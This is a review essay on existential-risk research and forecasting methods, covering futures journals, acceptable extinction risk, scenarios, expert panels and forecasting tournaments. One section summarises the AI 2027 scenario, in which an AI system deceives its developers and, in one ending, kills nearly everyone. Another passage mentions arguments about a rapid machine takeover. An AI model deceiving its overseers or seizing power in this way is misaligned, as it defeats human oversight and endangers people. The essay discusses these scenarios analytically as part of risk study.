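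| *Foresight*, 2019 | Olle Häggström (mathematics) and Catherine Rhodes (biosecurity policy) | Island refuges, overpopulation, AI, the very long-term future |

The 2009 issue included a framework for writing extinction scenarios. In the opening editorial, *Are we doomed?*, Tonn and MacGregor (2009) thought it would be hard to kill the last humans, but that several dangers might combine in unlikely ways to do it. This interest in combined dangers appeared in a futures journal five years before Baum and Handoh's paper, although it is supposed to be typical of the third wave.

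William Bainbridge, a sociologist, wrote in the same issue about demographic collapse. Bruce Tonn and the physician Christopher Tonn cite his article for the claim that humanity will die out if the average number of children per woman falls below 2.1 and never recovers. The arithmetic is right, but extinction would take a long time. If the whole world had Japan's rate of 1.4, each generation would be two-thirds the size of the one before, and eight billion people would shrink to one in about 56 generations, or roughly 1,700 years. The claim therefore depends mainly on the assumption that the average never recovers, since people would have many centuries to change their minds.

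For the 2015 issue, Baum and Tonn wanted papers on what to do about the threats, because they thought most earlier work had been about how large or morally important the threats were. They sent out an open call and did not try to balance the subjects. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher, argued that building refuges is probably not worth the money. A refuge only helps in a disaster severe enough to kill nearly everyone outside it but mild enough to spare the people inside, and some isolated populations already exist. Baum and two co-authors described how a refuge underground, under water or in space could survive without help from the Earth's surface. Their paper is compatible with Beckstead's because they did not claim that such a refuge would be worth the money.

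Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce calculated that humanity could live for at least five years without normal farming. People could, for example, grow mushrooms on dead trees and feed natural gas to edible bacteria. Steve Fuller, in his defence of Herman Kahn, had wanted more of this kind of preparation for life after a catastrophe. The calculation shows what is technically possible, but people would also need governments to keep working and share the food.

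Also in the 2015 issue, Miles Brundage admired Bostrom's *Superintelligence* but complained that it gave little guidance on which AI technologies to speed up and which to slow down. The issue also included a survey of four English-speaking countries, in which 39 per cent of respondents put the chance that humans will be "wiped out" within a century at 30 per cent or more. Many of them may not have meant the number literally, but the result suggests that worry about extinction is not confined to philosophers.

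Many of the papers in the 2018 issue came from CSER's first conference on catastrophic risk. In *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh identified a common complaint that researchers had concentrated on sudden "knock-out" events. Three legal scholars from Copenhagen wrote instead about "boring apocalypses", in which an already fragile society collapses under a series of small shocks. Peter Kareiva and Valerie Carranza thought films about environmental disasters mislead people by blaming greedy villains, when the worst surprises may come from ignorance of how ecosystems work. Bostrom had given a similar warning about good-story bias.

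Other researchers, who worked on Europe's Human Brain Project, wrote in that issue that speculation about general AI was somewhat premature and a distraction from the effects of simpler systems. Progress since then has made "premature" look wrong, but people still argue about whether such speculation is a distraction, which is a question of priorities.

The 2019 issue grew out of two months of daily seminars in Gothenburg in 2017, with Sandberg as scientific leader. A Swedish radio journalist was surprised by how happy the participants seemed while discussing extinction. The issue's ten papers expressed a range of views. Häggström wrote about how hard it would be to predict the goals of a superintelligent machine, while Karim Jebari and Joakim Lundborg argued that a very rapid machine takeover was unlikely.

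Tonn describes this work as part of futures studies, but few of the other contributors were futurists by training. Computer scientists, philosophers, engineers, an astrophysicist and several lawyers wrote for the later issues. *Futures* and *Foresight* accepted interdisciplinary work, which was useful to authors whose own disciplines had no journal for research on extinction.

### Tonn's acceptable risk of extinction

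Tonn also asked how high a risk of extinction a generation may accept. Regulators routinely ask how much risk is acceptable from ordinary dangers. In the United States, for example, they often tolerate a pollutant if it adds no more than one in a million to a person's lifetime risk of cancer.

Tonn (2009), in *Obligations to future generations and acceptable risks of human extinction*, started from three duties to unborn people. As their names suggest, the fairness criterion concerns treating later generations no worse than our own, the unfinished business criterion what humanity has still to accomplish, and the maintaining options criterion leaving later generations free to choose their own paths. Tonn derived an acceptable extinction risk from each duty, and all were at or below 10⁻²⁰ (one in a hundred billion billion).

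Bostrom's more cautious estimate of the number of possible future lives is 10¹⁶. A 10⁻²⁰ risk to all of them is an expected loss of 10⁻⁴ lives, so Tonn's limit is 10,000 times stricter than a rule that allowed one expected death.

Nobody could show that humanity meets Tonn's limit. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Michael Bonsall at FHI used the age of our species to estimate the risk of extinction from natural causes. If that risk were 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance that humans would have survived for 200,000 years would be less than one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. But even if Tonn's limit applies to a single year, 1 in 14,000 is nearly sixteen powers of ten above it, and the estimate doesn't cover the risk from new weapons or machines.

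Another difficulty, which Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg described in 2010, is that the chance of a mistake in calculating an extremely small risk can be much bigger than the risk itself. Suppose a physicist puts the probability of some disaster at 10⁻²⁰, but one such calculation in 10,000 is wrong, and in those cases the real probability is one in a million. The overall risk is then about 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁶, or 10⁻¹⁰, which is ten billion times Tonn's limit.

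Tonn nevertheless argued in a follow-up, *Preventing the Next Mass Extinction*, that humanity meets the standard for its own extinction "by chance, not by design". That is very hard to believe. Tonn and Stiefel (2014), in *Human extinction risk and uncertainty*, started from nearly the opposite position, that many people agree the risk is high and intolerable. They asked when society should act, and described the risk over 1,000 years with a lower and an upper probability. This approach is more practical because a government can see from a range of one in a million to one in ten that experts know very little and that the danger could be serious. A single average would hide how little the experts know.

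Tonn and Bostrom both concluded that almost any risk of extinction is too high, but for different reasons. Bostrom added up possible future lives, so any further reduction in risk has value. Tonn set a limit on acceptable risk, and a generation that managed to get below it would have done its duty. They also wanted to protect different things. Tonn and Tonn list "protecting the essential nature of what it means to be human" among our obligations. A world that permanently banned radical human enhancement might meet that obligation, but it would be a "crunch" in Bostrom's 2002 classification.

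### Do the two fields read each other?

Futurists who write about extinction cite Bostrom and Rees but sometimes use their ideas differently. Tonn and Tonn, for example, use Bostrom's term "whimper" for a population that slowly dies out for lack of children, whereas Bostrom used it for a posthuman civilisation in decline.

There is less evidence of citation in the other direction, from catastrophic-risk research to futures studies, even in futures journals. Three of the ten references in Baum and Tonn's editorial are to work in futures journals, and all three are about catastrophe. None of the five references in Häggström and Rhodes's editorial for *Foresight* is to a work of futures studies. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted closer ties with people who study disaster response, risk analysis, risk communication and risk governance. They did not list futures studies, although *Futures* was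 publishing their issue and they thanked its editor for his guidance.

Editorials are a very small sample, and the larger studies were not designed to answer this question. Jehn and colleagues did not count citations to futures studies, but their data show that a small group of authors wrote most of the general, conceptual papers, the only kind that often appeared in *Futures*. Baum, the most prolific of them, edited the 2015 issue and wrote or co-wrote three of its ten papers. A few prolific authors and some special issues could therefore account for much of the apparent link between the fields.

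Daye examined which works are cited together in 500 futures studies publications spanning about ten years. The works fell into four groups, covering the field's political and intellectual programme, its theory of knowledge, its methods and its use of scenarios. Some works on catastrophic risk may belong to one of these groups, but none of the groups was devoted to the subject, so it has evidently not become a main topic in the field.

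Reviews that select articles by journal are less useful, because any that include *Futures* will count an article on extinction refuges as futures studies, whether or not its author has read any work in that field. Alex Fergnani mapped futures studies in 2019 from ten leading journals, and The Millennium Project's *Exploring the research dynamics of futures studies* (2023) announced a similar analysis of six. Jehn and colleagues, however, have made their data public, so someone could count how many of their 1,105 documents cite Polak, de Jouvenel or Inayatullah, though judging by the editorials, the number is probably small.

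## Forecasts, scenarios and expert panels compared, 2009–2026

Catastrophic-risk researchers may seldom cite futurists, but they use many of the same tools. They write scenarios, question panels of experts and search for early signs of trouble. A vivid story is easy to mistake for an estimate, and an estimate for a measurement, so it helps to know each method's inputs and outputs.

| Method | What goes in | What people do | What comes out |
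|---|---|---|---|
| Written scenario | Known dangers and guesses about how they interact | Link them in a story | One possible course of events |
| Role-play | A starting situation and some rules | Act as governments or companies and respond to each other | A record of decisions and their results |
| Horizon scan | Little-known issues suggested by experts | Score, discuss and score again | A short ranked list |
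| Probability model | Past data and assumptions about causes | Calculate | A probability, sometimes with a range |
| Forecasting tournament | Precisely worded questions | Estimate, argue and revise | Many people's probabilities, with reasons |

### Extinction scenarios

The 2009 special issue of *Futures* included several stories of how humanity might die out. Its editors wrote one of them. Tonn and MacGregor (2009), in *A singular chain of events*, built theirs from three blocks:

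1. Within a few years, a series of events kills a large part of the world's population.
2. Civilisation regresses, the survivors lose much of their technology, and their numbers keep falling.
3. The global environment changes in ways that the remaining people are unprepared to handle. The last human being suffocates by the year 3000.

None of these events needs to be able to kill everyone on its own. An industrial society might survive the final change with sealed buildings and bottled oxygen, but by then nobody would be able to make them. Researchers who study each hazard separately could miss this kind of danger.

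The American futurist Peter Bishop co-wrote a much faster story for the same issue. In *The seventh mass extinction* (Carpenter and Bishop 2009), humanity dies out by about 2080. Global warming brings famine, floods and wars over resources. A series of deadly engineered organisms follows, and then an object from space hits the Earth. The impact would be a large coincidence, since an asteroid a kilometre across arrives about once in half a million years, which makes the chance of one in any 70-year period roughly 1 in 7,000.

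Every added event makes a story less likely, even if it makes the story more convincing. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has about an 11 per cent chance of happening. An unlikely scenario can still be useful. Lopes (2009), in *Human extinction scenario frameworks*, defends such exercises as a way to learn how to change before a catastrophe happens. In Tonn and MacGregor's story, for example, stores of tools and manuals might stop the survivors from losing their technology.

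Theodore Gordon, Olaf Helmer's partner in the 1964 Delphi study, had already approached the year 3000 differently. For *Millennium 3000 Scenarios*, Glenn and Gordon asked a panel to rate factors that might shape the next thousand years by plausibility, importance and how far people could influence them. They drafted six scenarios from the answers and sent them back to the panel for corrections. The titles in the Millennium Project's *Very Long-Range Scenarios* (2012) range from "Still Alive at 3000" to "End of Humanity and the Rise of Phoenix". Gordon used repeated questions here to produce varied scenarios, whereas in 1964 he had used them to narrow a range of dates. Tonn and MacGregor started with a fixed ending and looked for a believable way to reach it. Their approach is more useful for preventing extinction, but it doesn't show the range of other possible outcomes.

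### Fiction, trends and role-play

Shahar Avin, who had worked on classifying global catastrophes at Cambridge, surveyed the ways people explore the future of artificial intelligence (AI) in a chapter he first wrote before 2020. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) gives four reasons why fiction is a poor guide. Writers have to entertain, they prefer machines with bodies, the most popular works represent few points of view, and hardly anyone holds an author responsible for misleading the public. A robot soldier, for example, is much easier to film than a program that decides who gets a loan. Nick Bostrom's "good-story bias" covers only the first problem, the need to entertain.

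Extrapolating from data has nearly the opposite weakness. People can agree on how fast computers have improved and still not know whether the trend will continue, because progress can speed up further progress or suddenly stall.

Games let the audience make choices. Avin helped write an addition to the computer game *Civilization V* in which players can gain an advantage by developing AI, but risk creating a superintelligence that ends the game for everyone. Players can only explore what the designers thought of, so Avin also considered exercises in which people work out the future together. His citation of Robert Jungk and Norbert Müllert's handbook on future workshops is good evidence of borrowing from the visionary tradition. He knew of no such workshop on the long-term future of AI.

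He chose role-play, and developed a game, *Intelligence Rising*, in which players act as AI companies and governments and decide what to build, what to regulate and whom to trust. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox had tried role-play at more than 30 events, each with 3 to 70 participants, and in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2020) they call the early findings promising for exploring what could happen and for training people to avoid strategic mistakes.

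A game can show a minister how quickly a promise to share safety research breaks down when a rival seems to be ahead, but it can't produce a probability. If 10 of 30 games ended in disaster, that would not mean the real chance was a third, because the designers chose the rules and the players knew nobody would die.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published the best-known AI scenario, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. It follows an imaginary American company month by month. During 2027 the company's AI systems take over programming and then research, and each generation helps to build the next. In the autumn, staff find signs that the latest system is deceiving them, and the story splits into two endings. In one, the company carries on because it fears a Chinese rival, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.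 In the other, the company slows down and builds systems whose reasoning people can follow, and a small committee of executives and officials ends up with immense power.

*AI 2027* treated 2027 as the most likely single year for these advances, although its authors' median dates were later. It also included numbers that readers could check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the quantities they could measure had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. By July 2026, with more data, they had raised the figure to about 75 per cent.

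*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that both men also moved their forecasts later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of AI that a company would rather keep than its entire staff of programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed the forecasts little.

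The revision of 10 November 2026 was much larger. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7 (2 to the power of 0.8). Less than three months earlier, even in the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4 per cent.

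All of them now think that during 2027 a leading company will probably have AI that it would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers. They give a chance of between 35 and 65 per cent that AI will surpass top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

They checked the first of these forecasts in several ways. Extending recent trends gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, and the runs of their main model that matched the new speed-up gave February 2027. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods depend on the same recent information about how much AI helps its developers. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere between 1.3 and 3. If AI's share was 80 per cent at both ends of that range, its contribution could be anything from 1.2 to 2.4.

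### When a scenario becomes a forecast

A scenario becomes a forecast when its authors say how likely it is, or commit to details that events could prove wrong by a known date. Tonn and MacGregor's story doesn't usefully meet this standard, since nobody can check it before the year 3000. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Extinction scenarios 2075* contains a scenario with an earlier date, but the decisive harm comes from an unspecified "X factor" in a new energy technology, and it would be hard to tell whether that had happened.

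Only parts of *AI 2027* are forecasts, including its numbers for 2025 and its claim that AI would soon speed up AI research. It also presents two alternative endings, without claiming to know which would follow. Anyone who quotes the book-length story as a prediction that AI will kill everyone in 2030 is ignoring the other ending.

The checkable parts of a long scenario can also progress at different rates, so "on schedule" has no single meaning for it. In July the measured quantities were moving at three-quarters of the scenario's pace, yet by November Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. Both can be true, because a company may get a lot of help from its own systems before they reach a particular score on a test.

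As with *The Limits to Growth*, accurate numbers for the early years would be little evidence that the story's ending is right. Faster research gives much support to the claim that AI will become very capable, but little to the separate claim that it will deceive its makers and kill them.

The November forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, but Kokotajlo and his colleagues urge the companies to pause. If the companies do, that assumption will not hold, and nobody will be able to score the forecast as right or wrong. Like the atomic scientists, Kokotajlo and his colleagues would be glad if their warning changed the outcome.

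### A Cambridge horizon scan

Horizon scanning begins with things that hardly anyone is discussing yet. Beard and Hobson (2024), in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, reprint a good example, the *Bioengineering Horizon Scan 2020*, which Luke Kemp of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk led. Its 38 participants looked for developments in biology that could matter in the coming years. One of the issues on their final list, the malicious use of chemicals that act on the brain, can illustrate how such a scan works:

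1. **Collection.** Each participant suggests a few issues and writes a short summary of each. Someone who follows brain research might point out that the same knowledge could help people make weapons.
2. **Scoring.** Everyone scores all the issues privately. An issue does well if it is plausible, important and not yet widely known. The organisers combine the scores and drop the weakest issues.
3. **Discussion.** The participants discuss the rest. A chemist might object that such substances are hard to spread through the air, and a lawyer might reply that police forces already want them for controlling crowds.
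4. **Rescoring.** They score the remaining issues again, still in private. The top 20 became the final list, which also included crops for a changing climate and genetic changes designed to spread through farm pests.

The scan keeps Delphi's repeated rounds, private answers and group feedback. It gives up strict anonymity, so a confident speaker can influence the others, although the votes that follow are private. Its organisers also do not ask for dates or probabilities.

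The search for novelty limits the list's usefulness to governments. Nuclear war would score badly because everyone has heard of it, and a health minister who spent money in the order of the list would favour new dangers over serious ones. The list is better used to choose what to study next. Specialists can then try to estimate the probability of any issue that looks alarming, though this may not be possible.

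### Ten ways to estimate the chance of extinction

*Extinction of the human species* says that extinction risk is difficult to estimate because some events are extremely rare, some have never happened, and some involve several dangers at once. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about one in six, but he meant this figure only to show the right order of magnitude.

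Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 numerical claims about 13 kinds of hazard. About 45 per cent of their sources relied at least partly on opinion, without direct reference to data, a model or an argument. This included every source on the threat from AI. They rated ten methods on four criteria:

| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
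|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract arguments, such as the doomsday argument | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted large models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
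| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Surveys that give some people more weight | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured panels, such as Delphi | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

A fault tree starts from a disaster and works back to its causes. An accidental nuclear war, for example, might require a false alarm and a leader who acts on it. If there is a 10 per cent chance of a serious false alarm in a year and a 1 per cent chance that a leader acts on it, the risk is one in a thousand a year. The calculation goes wrong if the same cause affects several parts of the system. Two backup generators that each fail in one storm in a hundred would fail together in one in 10,000 if their failures were independent, but if both are in the same cellar, one flood can stop them. Bayesian networks handle such connections better,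 though someone has to supply a probability for each connection.

Simple models can look more objective than they are. Two groups estimated the risk that laboratory research on influenza would start a pandemic by multiplying the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it would escape. Their estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million. The historical record can also mislead. An asteroid strike with a 0.4 per cent chance each year has a 67 per cent chance of not happening in a given century, so a century without one is weak evidence of safety. Data on near misses can supplement the historical record.

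A less obvious problem with surveys is that multiplying the median answers to two questions can give a different result from the median of the experts' own overall estimates. Suppose three experts put the chance of superintelligent AI at 90, 50 and 10 per cent, and the chance that it would then kill everyone at 1, 50 and 90 per cent. Both medians are 50 per cent, which gives an overall chance of 25 per cent. But multiplying each expert's two answers gives about 1, 25 and 9 per cent, with a median of 9.

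Beard and colleagues wanted researchers to use Delphi and related methods more. One of these, the IDEA protocol, lets experts argue directly before they give private final estimates, and doesn't push them towards agreement. Experts' answers can also depend heavily on the questioner. When David Manheim asked infectious-disease experts about a natural disease that kills a billion people, they tended to dismiss the idea. He then asked what properties such a disease would need and why it could not exist. Only one still called it impossible, because public health services would always stop it. None would let him quote them, because they feared for their reputations. Pressing experts this hard may also push them towards an answer, but in this case it at least drew out their reasons.

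### Futurists' scenarios and Baum's reply

Beard and colleagues acknowledge that some futurists would rather describe several futures than estimate the chance of any. They argue that people need more than this to choose which danger to work on, or to decide whether to allow an experiment that could lead to either a vaccine or a weapon. They want researchers to combine the scenarios into one assessment.

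Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel proposed one way to estimate the risk of human extinction. An assessor imagines one extinction scenario after another, judges what share of possible futures each represents, and stops when few scenarios remain. The sum of these shares is the estimate. The method makes the assessor think about how extinction would happen. But nobody can list all possible futures, and a more imaginative assessor could easily arrive at a higher estimate.

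Seth Baum replied to the review in the same year. GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* summarises three points. The first is that a disaster's probability and its severity belong together:

P(existential catastrophe) = P(event) × P(severity passes the threshold, given the event)

In 1964, RAND's panel put the chance of a major war within 25 years at 20 per cent or more. If such a war had a 10 per cent chance of ending civilisation, the existential risk from it was at least 2 per cent. Most of the studies that Beard and colleagues reviewed covered only the event, not whether it would end civilisation, so Baum concluded that they had not measured existential risk, at least by Beard and colleagues' definition. This objection is strong, and to answer it researchers have to study what survivors would do. They have little evidence about this, as Herman Kahn's guesses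 about recovery show.

Baum also noticed that the better methods in the table are harder to use, and concluded that there is no easy way to get a good estimate. Third, he argued that a probability estimate matters only if it could change a decision. If a government can make a warning system safer at no cost, it should do so however likely war is.

In their reply, *Existential Risk Assessment*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) accept the trade-off but insist that researchers could easily do better on both counts. This seems right, since their review had found that a few hours of training can teach most people to judge how uncertain they are, and writing down one's reasons and giving a range takes little time. The review suggests that researchers hold back because admitting doubt can make them less credible and clear reasoning is easier to attack.

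They also point out that "existential catastrophe" can involve a value judgement. A threshold such as the collapse of civilisation is easier to use in Baum's formula than the loss of humanity's potential.

Baum's point about decisions is true of improvements that have no downsides, but most have some. The influenza experiments might help vaccine makers but might also start a pandemic. Whether to allow them depends heavily on the probability of a pandemic, and two estimates of that probability differed by a factor of ten million.

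### The tournament of 2022

One possible remedy was to find better forecasters. In the 2010s the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues asked more than 2,000 people to forecast world events and found that some, whom they called superforecasters, did consistently well. The superforecasters beat professional intelligence analysts, though their accuracy fell significantly for events more than a year away.

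The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 superforecasters and experts took part. They went through four stages:

1. Everyone made forecasts alone.
2. Participants discussed them in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters.
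3. The organisers combined these into mixed teams.
4. Each team read the arguments of another team and could revise its forecasts again.

Because forecasts about 2100 could not be checked in 2022, the organisers paid for accuracy on nearer-term questions and also rewarded explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* gives the final medians for the probability of human extinction caused by AI by 2100 as 3 per cent among experts and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters. For an AI catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the experts' median was 12 per cent and the superforecasters' was about 2 per cent. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the plan was to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill to produce good joint predictions. Months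 of discussion hardly brought the two groups' estimates closer.

Reporting the disagreement was arguably more honest than reporting narrow ranges, as in 1964, which were sometimes wrong. The eightfold gap may also matter less than it seems. With eight billion people alive, a 3 per cent chance of extinction means an expected 240 million deaths, and 0.38 per cent means 30 million. By Baum's test, a government that would spend heavily to prevent either toll doesn't have to wait for the two groups to agree.

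By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-term questions could be scored. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the experts and superforecasters about equally accurate overall. Both groups had expected slower progress in AI than occurred, and the superforecasters were less accurate on this subject. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, the experts had given a 21 per cent chance to the score that AI reached on a test of difficult mathematics, and the superforecasters had given it 9 per cent. For a test of general knowledge, the figures were 25 and 7 per cent.

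This gives some reason to trust the experts more about the speed of AI progress. It supports their extinction estimates much less, because a person can be right that AI will improve quickly and wrong about how dangerous it will be. The tests provide some evidence about what Baum calls the event, but almost none about its severity.

### The panels of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results from April and May. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most panellists will agree that AI can outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

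The superforecasters, who had been more cautious about AI in 2022, now gave a slightly earlier date. The two groups gave nearly the same odds that AI will matter as much as electricity by 2040 (35 and 34 per cent) or as much as agriculture (24 and 23 per cent). Since the previous summer, the superforecasters had raised their estimates about twice as much as the experts had. Events seem to have brought the groups together more than argument did, although this is not the 2022 panel and these questions are not about extinction.

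The panel may still be underestimating the pace of AI progress. The median expert expected AI to complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80 per cent reliability, by the end of 2026. METR had already measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, while heads of AI companies had been only a little too optimistic.

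The dates of 2050 and 2027 can't be compared directly. The panel was asked about nearly all office work at a limited cost, and answered before METR's report on Anthropic, whereas Lifland and colleagues expect a system in 2027 that does AI research. But they do disagree with the panel, because they also think AI that beats top experts at virtually everything could well arrive before 2028.

In September, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gave the experts' estimates of the chance of an AI-related catastrophe as 0.3 per cent by 2030 and 2 per cent by 2050. The 2022 question ran to 2100, so these estimates cannot show that experts worry less than they did then. The same article contrasts them with a 25 per cent chance of human extinction, which it attributes to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, but his estimate was for things going "really,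 really badly", which covers much more than extinction.

The institute also launched a dashboard where several AI models forecast catastrophic risks and update their estimates. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. He adds that researchers still need to learn how quickly the AI forecasters' accuracy declines on other kinds of question. The models have no resolved cases of extinction to learn from, so their estimates are as doubtful as everyone else's. The estimates are at least cheap to produce, and a user can change one assumption and get a new one within minutes.

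### One question, three methods

By October 2026, newspapers were discussing "P(doom)", the probability that AI would kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had just put it above 10 per cent. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, mocks the idea that people who can't keep a complicated subject in their heads should make up a number instead. His complaint is fair about a number on its own, but the alternatives leave out other things when the question is how likely an AI catastrophe is this century.

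The tournament made the question of catastrophic risk answerable by specifying a number of deaths and a date. Informed people's estimates differed by a factor of about six, and they still disagreed after hearing each other's arguments. The tournament could not show who was right, and it did not count outcomes that leave people alive, however bad.

*AI 2027* describes how a catastrophe could come about. A reader can object to a particular step, such as nobody unplugging the deceptive system, and an official can see which decision separates the two endings. The scenario doesn't give the probability of either ending, and readers must decide for themselves whether the ending in which people survive is a good one. A world in which a small committee controls all the most powerful machines is not a catastrophe by the tournament's definition, because few people have died.

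An interpretive workshop would probably start there. An imagined one includes a nurse, a translator, a programmer from an AI company and a farmer whose land adjoins a data centre. The translator argues that losing all say in how the world is run would be a catastrophe, even if everyone were fed. The programmer disagrees and would accept the committee if the alternative were extinction. The farmer asks who agreed to take the risk. Then they discuss the word "race", which appears in many arguments for moving fast and suggests that there is a finishing line and a winner, and that anyone who stops has lost. The nurse suggests comparing AI to a new drug, which must be tested before anyone may sell it.

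Such a group could discover that its members mean different things by "catastrophe", and might think of policies the forecasters had not considered. But comparing AI to a drug doesn't prove that it can be tested like one, and four people's fears are no guide to how likely the feared events are.

The group could, however, give forecasters in a future tournament a better question, such as how likely it is that by 2100 fewer than a hundred people, with the help of AI, will be able to overrule every government. Experts and superforecasters might disagree about that too, and someone would still have to write a believable account of how it could happen.

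## The dispute over whose future is being protected, 2019–2026

People who want to protect humanity's future disagree about what that future should be. In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp (2021) argued that their colleagues had built one very unusual idea of it into the study of existential risk. Both worked at leading centres in the field, Cremer at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. They wrote that the dominant approach relies on values few people share, uses flawed methods and recommends dangerous policies. Others made harsher accusations, and a few futures scholars joined in.

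### The techno-utopian approach

Cremer and Kemp call the dominant approach "techno-utopian" and find three beliefs in it:

1. A future with the most advanced technology possible could contain an enormous amount of value, especially if posthuman beings live better lives than ours.
2. Failing to reach that future would be an existential catastrophe, even if nobody died.
3. People today have an overwhelming duty to prevent such a failure, if necessary by exceptional measures.

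These beliefs draw on transhumanism and on total utilitarianism, which aims for the largest possible sum of well-being. They also draw on strong longtermism, the view that in some situations we ought to choose whatever does most for the very distant future. Cremer and Kemp find the approach mainly in Nick Bostrom's papers, and also in later books such as Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020). They admit that an author may hold only some of the beliefs.

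Under Bostrom's definition of existential risk, a billion years of fair and sustainable life with little invention belongs in the same class as extinction in a nuclear war. Two outcomes can belong to one class without being equally bad, just as shoplifting and bank robbery are both theft, so critics such as Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, are not quite right to complain that he equates them.

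But Bostrom's rule of thumb, maxipok, favours whatever gives the best chance of avoiding everything in the class, and here that has an odd result. A policy that guaranteed the quiet billion years would score zero, so it would lose to one with a 90 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of a flourishing posthuman civilisation. Bostrom could make an exception, and most people would probably want him to.

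Cremer and Kemp have less evidence about what most people want. In one survey, 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In another, from 2007, 90 per cent of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association were men. But neither survey covered the general public, and the make-up of an association's membership doesn't show how many other people would agree with it. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows what most people want, and that an unpopular belief can be true. They argue that a field which hopes to act for everyone should not rely on a single moral view.

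People can also condemn extinction without holding any of the three beliefs, because it would kill everyone now alive. Ord adds that it would betray the efforts of earlier generations. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns objects to the suffering and trauma it would cause, but not to future people never being born.

Cremer and Kemp accept that many moral views condemn extinction, but they doubt that many of them support strong longtermism. Counting future people can greatly change the estimated cost of saving a life. A hypothetical programme that costs $10 billion and lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million would save an expected 8,000 of the eight billion people now alive, at $1.25 million each. Rich countries are often willing to spend more than that to prevent a death on the roads, but charities that fight malaria can save a life for a few thousand dollars. If Bostrom's cautious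 figure of 10¹⁶ future lives is included, the cost falls to about a dollar per life. Someone who ignores future people may still want the programme, but only a longtermist has a strong reason to give it priority.

### Separating the risk from the ethics

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp 2024), a later version of the paper, argues that researchers should separate questions that the usual definitions combine. Scientists can study how likely a global catastrophe is and how likely it is to end in extinction. Whether extinction would be bad, and which kinds of society are worth having, are ethical questions. A climate scientist can, for example, estimate how soot would affect harvests without deciding whether posthumans would be better than us.

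Combining the questions causes confusion. Ord's one-in-six estimate of existential risk, for example, includes permanent collapse and lasting dystopia, but journalists keep reporting it as the chance of extinction.

Ord wants humanity to reduce existential risk to a very low level before it takes up the ethical question of what its potential is, in a "Long Reflection." Cremer and Kemp object that nobody can tell what threatens humanity's potential without already knowing what that potential is. A transhumanist, for example, would see a permanent ban on enhancing the human body as a threat, while someone who fears a genetic upper class would see the enhancement itself as the threat.

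Ord's order, in which people secure their survival first and argue about the future later, works well enough for some dangers. People can deflect an asteroid before they settle the argument about enhancement, since an impact that killed everyone would end that argument too. Cremer and Kemp more or less accept this for extinction. The order fails for dystopia, because people cannot prevent a dystopia without judging which societies are bad.

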